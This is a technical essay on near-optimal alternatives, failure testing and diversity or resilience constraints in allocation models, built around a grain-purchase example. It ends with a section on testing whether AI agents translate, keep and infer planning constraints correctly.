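Another version keeps the cost constraint and finds the smallest and largest possible amount of one item, or one group of items, at a time. *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model* (2019) did this for groups of generators, storage and power lines. In a linear model, a near-optimal plan exists for every total between a group's minimum and maximum, but not for every way of dividing that total among the group's items.

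Energy planners now use these methods widely, because the cheapest design is often only slightly cheaper than very different ones. *Near-optimal energy planning strategies with modeling to generate alternatives* (Lombardi, van Greevenbroek and colleagues, 2025) compares six studies of power and energy systems in Europe and the United States. When designs could cost 2% more than the cheapest one, wind capacity could change by up to 47% of the cheapest design's total renewable capacity, and solar capacity by up to 68%. The paper also reports that the cheapest designs tend to crowd wind farms into the few windiest places, where residents may well oppose them.

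Lombardi and colleagues recommend quickly testing any claim that an item is indispensable by minimising that item within a set budget. The claim is probably sound if the item hardly shrinks, but if it falls to zero, the item reflected only a mild preference in the model.

### How much the grain order can change

Compared with buying everything from A, each tonne bought from B adds $5, each tonne from C adds $10 and each tonne from D adds $30. A margin of 2.5% on $200,000 is $5,000, so the near-optimal orders are those with

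5b + 10c + 30d ≤ 5,000

Minimising and maximising each supplier's tonnage gives these ranges:

| Supplier | 1% margin | 2.5% margin | 5% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600–1,000 | 0–1,000 | 0–1,000 |
| B | 0–400 | 0–1,000 | 0–1,000 |
| C | 0–200 | 0–500 | 0–1,000 |
| D | 0–67 | 0–167 | 0–333 |

Within the 2.5% margin, A's share can be anything from nothing to the whole order, so cost is only a weak reason to concentrate the order on A. But the table doesn't show which amounts can be combined. If A gets nothing, the only order within the margin is 1,000 tonnes from B, which is just as concentrated. C can supply 500 tonnes only if A supplies the other 500. Lombardi and colleagues warn about the same misreading in energy plans, where onshore and offshore wind may each be able to replace the other, but the system may still need one of them.

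The method of Brill, Chang and Hopkins starts from the all-A order. Minimising A's tonnage gives the all-B order, and minimising the total from A and B then gives 500 tonnes from A and 500 from C. These searches are also linear programs, so they return corners too. The buyer can average two of the plans to get a less extreme one that stays within the margin. The buyer can also minimise the largest order. At a 2.5% margin, this gives a third each from A, B and C, uses the full $5,000 and cuts the concentration index from 1 to 0.33.

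The margin determines which allocations reviewers see. The even split between A and C costs exactly 2.5% more than the cheapest order, so a 2% margin would have excluded it. Lombardi and colleagues note that energy planners often choose a margin between 2% and 20%, with only narrow evidence from British energy history and pilot studies with stakeholders. Trying several margins is safer. *Broad Ranges of Investment Configurations for Renewable Power Systems* (2021) uses five between 1% and 8%.

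### An industrial site in Germany

A plan that is nearly the cheapest at today's prices may be an expensive mistake at tomorrow's. Schricker, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, studied this for an industrial energy system in Germany that faces uncertain prices for energy and carbon permits. For each price scenario ω, they first calculated the lowest cost for a planner who knew the prices in advance. The regret of plan x is its extra cost compared with that ideal:

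regret = (cost of x in ω − lowest cost in ω) / lowest cost in ω

Schricker and colleagues accepted a plan as an alternative only if its regret stayed within a chosen tolerance in every scenario. *G-ORACLE* (2026), which presents another search method, mentions an earlier approach that found the near-optimal designs for each historical weather year and kept those common to all years. Schricker and colleagues searched directly for plans that work in every scenario, so they didn't spend time on plans that work in only one.

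In the grain purchase, suppose A's price could be $200 or $210 when the order goes through. Buying everything from A has a regret of 0% at $200 and 2.4% at $210, while buying everything from B has a regret of 2.5% at $200 and 0% at $210. An almost even split has a regret of at most about 1.2%. If the buyer accepts a regret of up to 2% at either price, A's share can be anything from 20% to 82%, which rules out both single-supplier orders.

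The best plan for the German site had a regret of 2.2% in its worst scenario. Plans designed for a single scenario had regrets of up to 30.9% when prices turned out differently. A small increase in tolerance gave much of the freedom to choose, since the ranges for equipment amounts at a 3.5% tolerance were already about 60% as wide as at 10%.

However, much of that freedom was surplus capacity, meaning extra equipment that a plan includes but hardly ever runs. A wide range may therefore show only that the budget has room for waste. The grain model avoids this because it fixes the total at 1,000 tonnes. If the total had only needed to be at least 1,000, a 2.5% margin would have allowed the buyer to order 25 unnecessary tonnes from A.

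### How the shared port comes to light

After seeing the first draft, suppose the buyer caps every supplier at 40% of the order. The solver returns 400 tonnes from A, 400 from B and 200 from C, which is within the 2.5% margin. The buyer then removes one thing at a time:

| What fails | Tonnes that still arrive |
|---|---|
| A | 600 |
| B | 600 |
| C | 800 |
| D | 1,000 |
| The port that A and B use | 200 |

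The first four rows come from the model's list of suppliers, and they look reassuring because at least 600 tonnes arrive whichever single supplier fails. The last row requires a list that doesn't come from the model. The buyer can make one by tracing each delivery from the supplier to the warehouse and writing down everything it depends on, such as a port, a road, a haulier or a bank. The same port then appears under both A and B, and removing it leaves 200 tonnes.

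If nobody can supply such a trace, the buyer can remove suppliers two at a time. Losing A and C, or B and C, leaves 400 tonnes, but losing A and B leaves only 200. That result is a reason to ask a shipping clerk what could stop A and B on the same day, even though the buyer's file puts the chance of both failing at just 0.25%.

Failures that trigger other failures make this kind of test harder. *A Column-Generation Approach to Length-Constrained Shortest Paths under Cascading Causal Failures* (2026) gives the example of a cyberattack in which losing one router brings down others, not necessarily its neighbours. It defines the closure of a set of elements as everything that would fail as a result of that set failing. A tester should therefore remove an element together with its closure. For the port, this means removing A and B, along with anything that depends on them.

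Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Four suppliers form six pairs, but 100 suppliers form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Researchers who study computer networks face the same problem and usually stop at small numbers of failures. *Network Analysis with Parametric NetKAT* (2026) checked real network maps for up to two broken links, and it left three failures out of another test because the program sometimes ran out of time.

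According to *Taming Imbalance and Complexity in WAN Traffic Engineering* (2024), recent methods for protecting network traffic save time by leaving out some failure scenarios, based on how reliable each link is. This is dangerous if the probabilities are calculated as though failures were independent. A grain buyer who did this and tested only events with a chance of at least 1% would keep every single-supplier failure but drop the loss of A and B together, which would seem to fall below that threshold but actually happens more than 4% of the time. It makes more sense to rank combinations by the damage they would do, then check by hand whether the worst ones have a common cause.

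### Searching for the worst change in conditions

Removing elements suits a plan with suppliers or routes, but many systems allocate by prediction. A hospital, for example, may give a scarce treatment to the patients with the highest predicted need. Such a system can fail when the mix of patients changes, even if nothing breaks. In *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift*, Ren, Byun and Wilder (2024) search for the change in the mix that would do the most harm.

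The change that most harms predictions may not be the one that most harms the allocation. Suppose an emergency department sees two types of patient. The first type's outcomes are very hard to predict, but these patients almost never need the scarce treatment. The second type's outcomes are easier to predict, but their needs vary a lot. A search for the patient mix with the least accurate predictions leads to a department full of the first type, where almost any allocation is fine. Searching for the worst allocation instead leads to one full of the second type, where choosing the wrong patient matters.

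Let Y be the patients' true needs and Ŷ the predicted ones. Z(Y) is the best allocation for someone who knows the true needs, and Z(Ŷ) is the one the system chooses. With f as the benefit, one version of the search is

maximise over Q the average of f(Z(Y), Y) − f(Z(Ŷ), Y)

subject to Q staying within a chosen distance of the data

Here Q is a possible distribution of future cases. Ren and colleagues build it in two stages, because patients who arrive on the same day aren't independent. The first stage draws a condition that affects everyone that day, such as the level of flu in the town. The second draws the individual patients given that condition. The search can change how often each kind of day occurs as well as the mix of patients within it. The shared port has the same structure. The common condition is whether the port is open, and the suppliers fail independently given that condition.

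This search is difficult because the effect of adding one patient depends on who else is there. Ren and colleagues prove that they can rewrite the problem in a form with diminishing returns, for which an approximate method is guaranteed to reach about 37% of the true maximum. The method did much better on small problems with eight people in each group. It always reached over 60% of the loss that a conventional solver found, and in 87% of the comparisons it reached over 80%.

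They tested the idea on US census data, treating each state as a separate group and giving limited help to people whom a model predicted to be unemployed or poor. In one task, the worst case for accuracy produced on average only 14% of the allocation loss in the true worst case, so a team that tested only accuracy would have underestimated the possible loss by a factor of about seven. The worst cases also differed between measures of the allocation itself, such as the number of people correctly helped and the fairness between racial groups. A reviewer should therefore run a separate search for each outcome that people care about.

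The method can only recombine and reweight people who appear in the data. Similarly, if a grain buyer's records include no port closure, reweighting them won't produce one. *3D-Learning* (2026) uses a diffusion model, the kind of program that generates synthetic images, and searches for the worst distribution the model can produce. It then trains the predictor to support good decisions under that distribution. In simulations of assigning computing resources to language models, this did better than older robust methods in both average and worst cases. The generator still learns from past data, so it may not produce an event unlike any in that data.

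*Deciding When to Decide* (2026) addresses the related question of when a change in conditions makes an allocation already in use worth revising. Some changes in the data don't affect the decision, while others change the best allocation but hardly affect the score of the current one. For example, if C cut its price to $195, the order from A would still cost $200,000, and a buyer who watched only that bill would not notice that a better order was available.

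### Limits of a review

These tests cover only the failures that a person or program simulates. A buyer who traces ports and roads but forgets export licences will approve an order that a single export ban could stop. Reviewers can reduce this risk by taking test events from other organisations' accidents and asking people outside the team to choose some of the tests.

A failing test also doesn't show what caused the failure. *Towards Safer Heuristics With XPlain* (2024) describes tools that look for the conditions in which a network's quick allocation rules perform badly. These tools can produce an example in which the network carries 30% less traffic under a rule than it would under the best allocation, but the operators have to work out why. The paper proposes XPlain to find the cause and all the other conditions in which the rule does badly. Without knowing the cause, a team may fix only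 the one example and leave the fault in place.

Large plans are hard to inspect even when all the information is available. Even Drossman and colleagues' simplified school timetable has 59,049 possible versions. Lombardi and colleagues mention an energy study that produced more than 50,000 results, and suggest sliders or decision trees to filter the options. Reviewers also need varied options more than they need a large number of them. Brill, Flach and colleagues (1990), in *MGA*, present experimental evidence that people working with a model make better decisions when they see a few different alternatives than when the alternatives are similar.

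Reviewers' reactions can also guide the search. Lombardi and Pfenninger (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs*, generated 260 designs for Portugal's energy system, all within 10% of the lowest cost. Reviewers only have to pick their favourite designs, without giving reasons. For each favourite, the method identifies the equipment whose amount differs from the average design by more than 15%, then searches for more designs with the same features. The second set contained more designs that suited the reviewers. But these reviewers were simulated, with five preferences that Lombardi and Pfenninger chose, such as avoiding a concentration of wind farms in one region. With real people, the method could search for designs with a feature that the favourites happen to share but nobody cares about.

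Finally, a repair can move the excess somewhere else, as it did when Dantzig capped bran and got large amounts of molasses instead. Suppose the grain buyer keeps the 40% cap and adds a rule that no more than 500 tonnes may pass through the port. The solver cuts B from 400 tonnes to 100, doubles C to 400 and buys the last 100 from D. If C and D turned out to use the same railway, half the order would now depend on it. The buyer should compare each draft with the previous one and start by tracing the deliveries that have grown.

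## Writing diversity and resilience requirements into the model

A buyer who knows about the shared port still has to put it into the model, and a solver can't use an instruction such as "don't depend too much on the port". The buyer must decide which quantity to limit, where to set the limit, and whether an order may exceed it for a penalty. A poor choice can add thousands of dollars to the bill and give very little protection.

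### Forms a requirement can take

In this table, xᵢ is the amount that goes to source or recipient i, sᵢ is its share of the total, Vᵢ is the value recipient i gets, and y is the amount that finally arrives.

| Form | Formula | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap or floor | l ≤ xᵢ ≤ u | Losing any one source would hurt | Treats linked sources as separate |
| Group quota | Σ xᵢ over group G ≤ u | Sources share a port, an owner or a region | Somebody must know the groups |
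| Concentration penalty | Add λ Σ sᵢ² to the cost | Spreading is desirable, but no level is essential | Hard to say what a given λ buys |
| Diminishing returns | Maximise Σ f(Vᵢ), where f flattens out | Every recipient needs something | The choice of f is a judgement about fairness |
| Limit on probability | P(y < 500) ≤ α | Harm starts at a clear threshold | Ignores how far below the threshold y falls |
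| Limit on the average bad outcome | Average y in the worst 5% of cases ≥ L | The size of a shortage matters | Depends on good probabilities |
| Single-failure rule | Σ xᵢ over sources that survive k ≥ need, for each failure k | Nobody knows the probabilities | Ignores any failure not on the list |

A plain floor forces the buyer to order from every supplier. Buyers more often want "nothing, or at least 100 tonnes", because a tiny order isn't worth a contract. That rule needs a variable zᵢ that is either 0 or 1, with 100zᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 400zᵢ.

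A quota can also fix proportions, for example by requiring that women make up half the audience for a job advertisement. An empty audience would satisfy this rule, so the model may also need a minimum audience size.

How well a concentration penalty works depends on the categories used to calculate it. Suppose the grain buyer calculates a concentration index over suppliers and adds $10,000 times that index to the cost the solver minimizes. The solver then orders about 583 tonnes from A, 333 from B and 83 from C. The grain costs $202,500, and 917 tonnes go through the port. If the buyer calculates the index over routes instead, the solver orders 750 tonnes from A and 250 from C. The grain still costs $202,500, but 250 tonnes avoid the port instead of 83.

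One family of diminishing-returns formulas uses f(V) = V^γ/γ. With γ = 1, the solver maximises total value. As γ approaches 0, f behaves like a logarithm and the solver maximises the product of the recipients' values, known as Nash welfare. As γ becomes very negative, the solver prioritises whoever is worst off. For the two clinics that share 100 nurses, with a benefit of 10 per nurse at the first and 9 at the second, maximising total value sends every nurse to the first clinic. Maximising Nash welfare splits them 50–50, and maximising the worse-off clinic's benefit sends about 47 to the first and 53 to the second.

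The modeller can limit the probability that fewer than 500 tonnes arrive by listing scenarios. The four grain suppliers and the port can each work or fail, which makes 32 scenarios. Each scenario gets a yes-or-no variable that must equal 1 if fewer than 500 tonnes arrive, and the probabilities of the scenarios marked 1 must add up to at most α. A limit on the average delivery in the worst 5% of cases, often called conditional value at risk, doesn't need these variables, so the model can remain a linear program.

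### The grain purchase under four sets of rules

With a 400-tonne cap on every supplier and on the port, the grain problem becomes

minimise 200a + 205b + 210c + 230d

subject to a + b + c + d = 1,000; a, b, c, d ≤ 400; a + b ≤ 400; a, b, c, d ≥ 0

This table compares the solution with those for looser rules:

| Caps | Order | Cost | Chance of under 500 tonnes, port ignored | Chance of under 500 tonnes | Average delivery in the worst 5% of cases |
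|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 A | $200,000 | 5% | 8.8% | 0 tonnes |
| 400 per supplier | 400 A, 400 B, 200 C | $204,000 | 0.7% | 4.7% | 234 tonnes |
| 400 per supplier, 400 through the port | 400 A, 400 C, 200 D | $210,000 | 0.7% | 1.1% | 538 tonnes |
| 500 per supplier, 500 through the port | 500 A, 500 C | $205,000 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 456 tonnes |

With no caps, the grain arrives only if the port is open and A delivers, so the chance of a shortage is 1 − 0.96 × 0.95, or 8.8%. With the 400-tonne supplier caps, closing the port leaves at most 200 tonnes. If the port is open, the delivery falls below 500 tonnes only when at least two of the three suppliers fail, and the chance of that is 0.725%. The chance of a shortage is therefore 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.00725, or 4.7%. With the port cap added, only A depends on the port, and A fails to deliver 8.8% of the time. The chance that at least two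 of A, C and D fail to deliver is 0.05² + 0.088 × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 1.1%.

A model that left out the port would give a risk of 0.7% with or without the port cap. Someone checking costs could use that model to argue that the cap wastes $6,000.

The order from A and C, in the last row, costs $5,000 less than the third and has a lower chance of a shortage, but it leaves exactly 500 tonnes if one supplier fails, whereas the third leaves at least 600. It is the better choice for a mill that needs 500 tonnes. For a mill that needs 600, it falls short 13.4% of the time and the third order only 1.1%. If the buyer needs 500 tonnes and limits the chance of a shortage to a figure of at least 0.44% but below 4%, the A and C order is the cheapest possible, because any order with less than 500 tonnes from C and D together falls short whenever the port closes.

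### The single-failure rule

Electricity grid operators have a standard resilience requirement, the N-1 criterion. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* includes it in European law. After a contingency, such as the loss of a line or a generator, the remaining equipment must be able to keep operating within its safety limits.

For the grain purchase, the single-failure rule requires that enough grain remain after any one failure on a list. If the order is 1,000 tonnes and the mill needs 600, no single failure may remove more than 400, which gives the 400-tonne caps on each supplier and the port. A need of 500 tonnes gives the 500-tonne caps. Calculating a cap from the need is better than choosing a round percentage.

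The N-1 criterion requires no probabilities, which is an advantage when nobody has reliable ones. But it requires a complete list of possible failures, and it offers no assurance when several failures happen together. On 28 April 2025, voltage rose, generators disconnected in a cascade, and continental Spain and Portugal lost power. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, concluded that an accumulation of circumstances had far exceeded the N-1 criterion.

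Red Eléctrica said the system had enough scheduled plants to meet demand and more than the recommended level of inertia, which is the resistance of heavy rotating machines to sudden changes in frequency. The problem was voltage control. The operator's daily calculations assumed that every plant would meet its legal duty to help control voltage, and by its account some did not. Red Eléctrica has an interest in blaming the generators, since it was responsible for scheduling them. According to EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, one generator became unavailable the night before and nobody replaced it. The number of voltage-controlling units scheduled for that day was the lowest of 2025.

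ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published the findings of a 49-member expert panel chaired by people from two unaffected operators. The panel blamed many interacting factors, including gaps in voltage control, differences in how plants regulated voltage, and rapid reductions in output.

### Which kind of diversity to require

The grid had many generators, but too few of them did the job that mattered that day. Similarly, counting grain suppliers reveals little about the risk of a shortage:

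| Order | Suppliers | Cost | Chance of under 500 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 A, 500 B | 2 | $202,500 | 4.2% |
| 500 A, 500 C | 2 | $205,000 | 0.4% |
| 400 A, 400 B, 200 C | 3 | $204,000 | 4.7% |
| 250 from each | 4 | $211,250 | 0.4% |

Two suppliers on separate routes are about ten times safer than three suppliers who send most of the grain through one port. By this measure, they are also as safe as all four suppliers, and they cost $6,250 less. A diversity rule should therefore count things that fail separately, which might be ports for grain and shifts or training programmes for hospital staff.

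Investors face the same difficulty when shares move together. *Risk Parity and Beyond* (2014) measures diversification by the effective number of uncorrelated bets:

N = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

where pₖ is the share of the portfolio's risk that comes from factor k, and the factors are uncorrelated with one another. Take two equally volatile assets with a correlation of 0.95. Their movements come from two uncorrelated factors, what they do in common and the difference between them. An even split cancels the difference, so all the risk comes from the common factor and N equals 1. The concentration index would count two equal holdings.

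*Risk Parity and Beyond* reports that setting a target for this number improved risk-adjusted performance on new data, compared with standard mean-variance optimisation. But the method has to estimate the factors from past returns, so it would miss the equivalent of a shared port that has never closed.

### Setting thresholds with shadow prices

The shadow price of a limit is the amount the buyer would save if the limit were loosened by one unit. Suppose each supplier is capped at 400 tonnes and there is no port cap. If A's cap rose by one tonne, the buyer would buy one more tonne from A at $200. The total is fixed, so the buyer would also buy one tonne less from C at $210, because cutting C's share saves the most. The bill would fall by $10, which is the shadow price of A's cap. The shadow price of B's cap is $210 − $205 = $5. The caps on C and D have a shadow price of zero because neither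 supplier has reached its cap.

Once the port cap is in place, an extra tonne through the port must come from B, because A is already at its own cap. That tonne would replace one from D, so the port cap's shadow price is $230 − $205 = $25. Raising A's cap alone would save nothing, because the port is full. A solver may instead report $30 for the port cap, because tightening it by one tonne would replace a tonne from A with one from D. The saving from loosening a limit and the cost of tightening it can differ when several limits meet at the same point.

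A shadow price holds only over a certain range. With the supplier caps fixed at 400 tonnes, tightening the port cap becomes steadily more expensive:

| Port cap | Change in the order | Cost of each tonne kept out of the port | Worthwhile if a tonne during a closure is worth at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 down to 600 | C replaces B | $5 | $132 |
| 600 down to 400 | D replaces B | $25 | $658 |
| 400 down to 200 | D replaces A | $30 | $789 |
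| Below 200 | No order is possible | – | – |

The last column divides the added cost of moving a tonne away from the port by the average gain in delivery. Moving the tonne does not change expected delivery when the port is open, because all the suppliers are equally reliable. When the port is closed, the tonne arrives 95% of the time instead of never. The buyer therefore gains 0.04 × 0.95 = 0.038 tonnes on average, and $5 / 0.038 is about $132. A buyer should set the port cap at 600 if they would pay $300 for an extra tonne during a closure, and at 400 if they would pay $700.

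This calculation gives every tonne that arrives during a closure the same value. If the mill cannot run on less than 500 tonnes, lowering the port cap from 800 to 600 costs $1,000 but still leaves only 400 tonnes during a closure, so the mill would stop anyway. A buyer with such a threshold should set the cap to meet it, and use the shadow price to check whether that cap is affordable.

### Who pays for diversity

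The grain buyer both pays for the protection and benefits from it, although A loses sales. But when a program divides resources among several recipients, one recipient's diversity requirement can mainly burden the others. *Robust Allocations with Diversity Constraints* (Shen, Gelauff and colleagues, 2021) studies when this happens.

A version of one of their examples has two advertisers. The first values only men's views of its advertisement, and all of them together are worth 10 to it. The second values only women's views, which are worth 9. Each gets what it wants. The first advertiser then requires its audience to be half women. If it receives a fraction x of the men's views, it must also receive a fraction x of the women's, so the values become 10x and 9(1 − x). The result depends on the allocation rule:

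- Maximising total value, 9 + x, gives x = 1. The first advertiser keeps its 10 and the second gets nothing.
- Maximising Nash welfare, 90x(1 − x), gives x = ½. The advertisers get 5 and 4.5.
- Helping whoever is worst off gives both about 4.7.

Helping the worst-off would seem less fair if the men's views were worth only 1 to the first advertiser. Equalising the two values would then give x = 0.9 and cut the second advertiser's value from 9 to 0.9. Maximising Nash welfare would still give each advertiser half of its original value, because the result doesn't depend on the scale on which each recipient measures value.

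Shen and colleagues prove that under Nash welfare, when one recipient adds a diversity constraint, every other recipient keeps at least a quarter of its previous value. No other welfare function in the family V^γ/γ guarantees any fixed fraction. No rule that wastes nothing and prefers more equal distributions of the same total can guarantee more than half. The Nash guarantee weakens as more recipients add constraints, falling to an eighth when three do.

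In simulations built from census data and Yahoo advertising bids, others usually lost less than 10% under Nash welfare. Most alternatives caused losses at least twice as large, although a rule close to prioritizing the worst-off did well on the census data. The census simulation included only 14 job categories and the Yahoo simulation only six advertisers, so the proofs are stronger evidence than the averages.

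**Participation limits.** A region, hospital or company may leave a shared system if it would do better alone. Okada (2026), in *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation*, adds a constraint for each region r:

average benefit in r with sharing ≥ average benefit in r without sharing

Sharing organs between regions can help everyone because an organ that suits nobody waiting locally may suit a patient elsewhere. But it moves organs from regions with many donors to regions with many patients. Okada roughly calibrated the model to US kidney data for 2023. A single national list produced 2.6% more transplants than 11 separate regional lists, but left four regions worse off. In the worst-hit region, a patient's chance of a transplant fell by 34 percentage points. A list with participation limits produced the same total without making any region worse off. The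 calibration assumes that a kidney has a 20% chance of suiting a given patient and that all patients gain equally from a transplant.

Okada's two-region example shows how a group constraint can hide a loss within the group. The first region has plenty of organs, and the second has few organs and many patients who would benefit greatly. Under the constraint, the first region's average benefit is the same as if it operated alone. But the chance of a transplant falls from 26% to 17% for its patients who would benefit less from one, while its other patients gain. Protecting every class of patient separately prevents this but reduces the total benefit by 4.4%.

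In this example, the shadow price of the participation limit makes the solution count a transplant in the first region as worth twice its medical benefit. Okada turns the solution into a priority list, with a lottery when patients register. The list places 46% of the first region's lower-benefit patients above the second region's higher-benefit ones. This may be unfair, since a participation limit protects whatever advantage a region already has. Okada argues for the limit because a shared system can't last if regions have reason to leave.

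**Limits on harm.** Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, put a floor under each person's welfare. If Uₙ is the welfare that person n gets from a system's decisions and wₙ is that person's weight, the problem is

maximise Σ wₙUₙ subject to Uₙ ≥ bₙ for every n

Uₙ measures how person n fares relative to random decisions, so a floor of zero means that nobody does worse than under random decisions. The solution is the same as maximising Σ (wₙ + ηₙ)Uₙ without floors, where ηₙ is the shadow price of person n's floor. The floors give extra weight only to people who would otherwise fall below them. The same method works for groups.

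A variant lets people accept some loss for the common good. With a public-spirit parameter γ between 0 and 1, a person accepts a loss if (1 − γ) × loss ≤ γ × gain in average welfare. At γ = 0 the person accepts no loss, and at γ = ½ the person accepts a loss up to the size of the gain in average welfare.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the floors on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared answers from language models. Without floors, some people were worse off than under random choices. Floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of that loss came from a small number of people whose floors were binding. The method assumes that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of measured features, so it can't protect anyone from a harm that those features leave out.

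### Too many constraints, or the wrong ones

Adding a constraint can never improve the model's own score, and each further unit of tightening usually worsens it by more. Suppose the grain buyer ignores the port and lowers a single cap that applies to every supplier. Between 500 and 333 tonnes, each tonne off the cap adds $15 to the bill. Between 333 and 250 tonnes, each tonne adds $75 because D has to supply the difference. At 250 tonnes, the order is split equally and costs $211,250, but it is at least as likely to deliver less than 500 tonnes as the $205,000 order from A and C.

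Research on investment gives the best argument for accepting some constraints that look wrong. Jagannathan and Ma (2003), in *Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios*, found that a ban on short selling, which means that no holding can be negative, often helped. In theory the ban should hurt, because when one factor moves most shares, the portfolio with the lowest risk for its return should hold large negative positions even if every estimate is perfect. With the ban, plain historical estimates of how shares move together did as well as more sophisticated ones.

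Shadow prices help to explain this. Suppose an investor wants the portfolio with the lowest variance. Write σᵢⱼ for the estimated covariance of assets i and j, wⱼ for the share held in asset j, and λᵢ for the shadow price of the rule wᵢ ≥ 0. The best portfolio under the ban satisfies, for some constant ν,

Σⱼ σᵢⱼwⱼ = ν + λᵢ for every asset i

The shares add up to 1, and λⱼwⱼ is always zero because an asset that the investor holds isn't at its limit. The condition is therefore equivalent to

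Σⱼ (σᵢⱼ − λᵢ − λⱼ)wⱼ = ν

Banning short selling has the same effect on the best portfolio as lowering the estimated covariances of the assets that the optimiser would otherwise sell short. Those assets tend to have the highest estimated covariances. The highest estimates are the most likely to be too high, so the ban partly corrects the errors.

In a small example, two assets have true volatilities of 20% and 21.4% and a correlation of 0.95. The portfolio with the lowest risk puts 115% in the first and −15% in the second, with a volatility of 19.98%, so a ban on negative holdings is the wrong constraint. Under the ban, the best portfolio holds only the first asset and has a volatility of 20%. If an analyst estimates the volatilities at 19% and 22%, the optimiser without a ban chooses 171% and −71%, and the true volatility is 20.3%. The ban therefore adds 0.02 percentage points of volatility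 when the estimates are right, but avoids about 0.3 points when they are wrong in this way.

Jagannathan, Ma and Zhang (2019) later corrected an error in the proof of one of the original paper's propositions, but this does not affect the derivation above. A ban on short selling can leave an investor with too few assets. A limit on total exposure, Σ|wᵢ| ≤ c with c above 1, is a looser alternative.

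This finding justifies a cap only when the cap blocks extreme choices that errors in the data make more likely. In the grain purchase, the prices are firm quotations, but the 5% failure rates are estimates. If A's true rate were 15%, an order placed entirely with A would fall short of 500 tonnes 18.4% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the even split between A and C. Limiting dependence on A is therefore useful even if the buyer has misjudged A's reliability.

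### When no allocation satisfies the rules

Constraints that can all be met now may conflict when circumstances change. Suppose C withdraws from the grain purchase. The port can bring in 400 tonnes and D can supply 400, so no order can reach 1,000. A solver will report that the problem is infeasible, and many solvers can identify a small set of conflicting constraints, but they can't determine which one should be relaxed.

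The buyer could settle this in advance by making the port cap soft. The constraint becomes a + b ≤ 400 + e, where e ≥ 0 is the excess, and the objective adds a penalty of p dollars per tonne of e. The penalty must be larger than the cap's shadow price of $25. If p is only $20, a tonne from B effectively costs $225, which is less than D's $230, so the solver will break the port cap even when C is available. With p at $50, the solver keeps to the cap until C withdraws, then orders 400 tonnes from A, 200 from B and 400 from D, for $213,000 before the penalty. That order leaves 600 tonnes dependent on the port, so the system should alert someone whenever e is above zero.

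Alternatively, the buyer could keep the port cap and let D supply 600 tonnes, for $218,000. That would leave 600 tonnes instead of 400 if the port were lost, but 400 instead of 600 if D were lost. The choice belongs to the principal and is easier to make before the order deadline.

Some requirements are impossible to meet with a fixed order size. If all 1,000 tonnes must still arrive after any single failure, an order of exactly 1,000 tonnes is not enough. The cheapest order that meets the requirement is 500 tonnes each from A, C and D, at $320,000. At that price, the buyer may well decide that a smaller guaranteed amount is enough.

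A floor is safer when it is based on an allocation known to be possible. Okada's participation limits can always be met because a shared system can copy the separate regional lists. The zero floors of Wojtowicz and colleagues can also always be met, since choosing at random gives everyone a welfare of exactly zero. A more generous floor for every group may be impossible to meet.

### Solutions that sit exactly on the limits

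When a constraint raises the cost of a plan, an optimiser will go right up to the limit. In the $210,000 grain order, A, C and the port are all at exactly 400 tonnes. A limit should therefore be set at a level the principal would accept every time.

The even split between A and C has no margin, because exactly 500 tonnes arrive if one supplier fails and the other delivers everything. If every delivery is 1% light, that outcome gives 495 tonnes, and the chance of receiving under 500 rises from 0.4% to 13.4%.

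To allow for light deliveries, the buyer could require that 520 tonnes still arrive if any one supplier fails, which lowers the cap on each supplier to 480 tonnes. The solver then orders 480 tonnes from A, 480 from C and 40 from D, for $206,000. The chance of a shortage is 1.1%, whether deliveries are full or 1% light. If every delivery is full, this is worse than the earlier plan's 0.4%, because the buyer now needs D's 40 tonnes to reach 500 if A or C fails. But for an extra $1,000, a slightly light delivery no longer stops the mill.

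## Testing whether AI models keep stated constraints and infer unstated ones

A grain buyer who has settled on limits of 400 tonnes for each supplier and for the port may describe them to an AI agent in plain words instead of writing the model by hand. Suppose the agent then orders 400 tonnes from A, 400 from B and 200 from C, which sends 800 tonnes through the port. Three different faults could produce this order:

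- **Translation:** the agent dropped the port limit when it turned the brief into a program.
- **Compliance:** the agent had the limit and broke it.
- **Inference:** the buyer forgot to mention the limit, and the agent didn't work out from the shipping records that the buyer would want one.

Each fault needs its own test, because a model can do well on one and badly on another. The scores below come from work published between June 2025 and September 2026, and some of the models were already old at the time. AI models improve quickly, so these scores are more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting how a system bought today would perform.

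### Constraints lost in translation

Refai and Ahmed (2025), in *Peering Inside the Black Box*, score a generated model by comparing its constraints with those of a correct one:

precision = correct constraints in the generated model / all constraints in the generated model

recall = correct constraints in the generated model / all constraints in the correct model

One example is an aircraft assignment problem with four constraints. A language model correctly wrote the constraints on availability and demand. It missed the capacity limit and the rule that each decision is yes or no, and it added a rule that quantities can't be negative. Its precision was 2/3 and its recall was 2/4. The solver still returned the optimal value, presumably because the missing constraints made no difference with those numbers. With other numbers, the same program could overload an aircraft.

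Low recall is usually a more serious problem than low precision. The extra rule in the aircraft model was harmless because a yes-or-no variable can't be negative. In tests of GPT-5, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek Math on four problems, Refai and Ahmed found that solution quality depended mainly on recall and on correct numbers within each constraint, and less on precision.

But recall weights every constraint equally. The grain brief has six besides the ban on negative amounts: the total, a cap on each of the four suppliers, and the port cap. A program that leaves out only D's cap or only the port cap has a recall of 5/6. Without D's cap, the program still returns the right order, because D supplies only 200 tonnes, but without the port cap, its order raises the chance of receiving less than 500 tonnes from 1.1% to 4.7%. A tester should therefore list the missing constraints as well as count them.

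Running the program exposes few of these faults. *SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes programs that crash or have no solution from programs that run normally but misrepresent the problem. Misrepresentation was the more common error on a collection of industrial problems. Three rounds of self-review corrected 66.7% of the errors that running the code exposes, but only 21.4% of the errors it does not expose.

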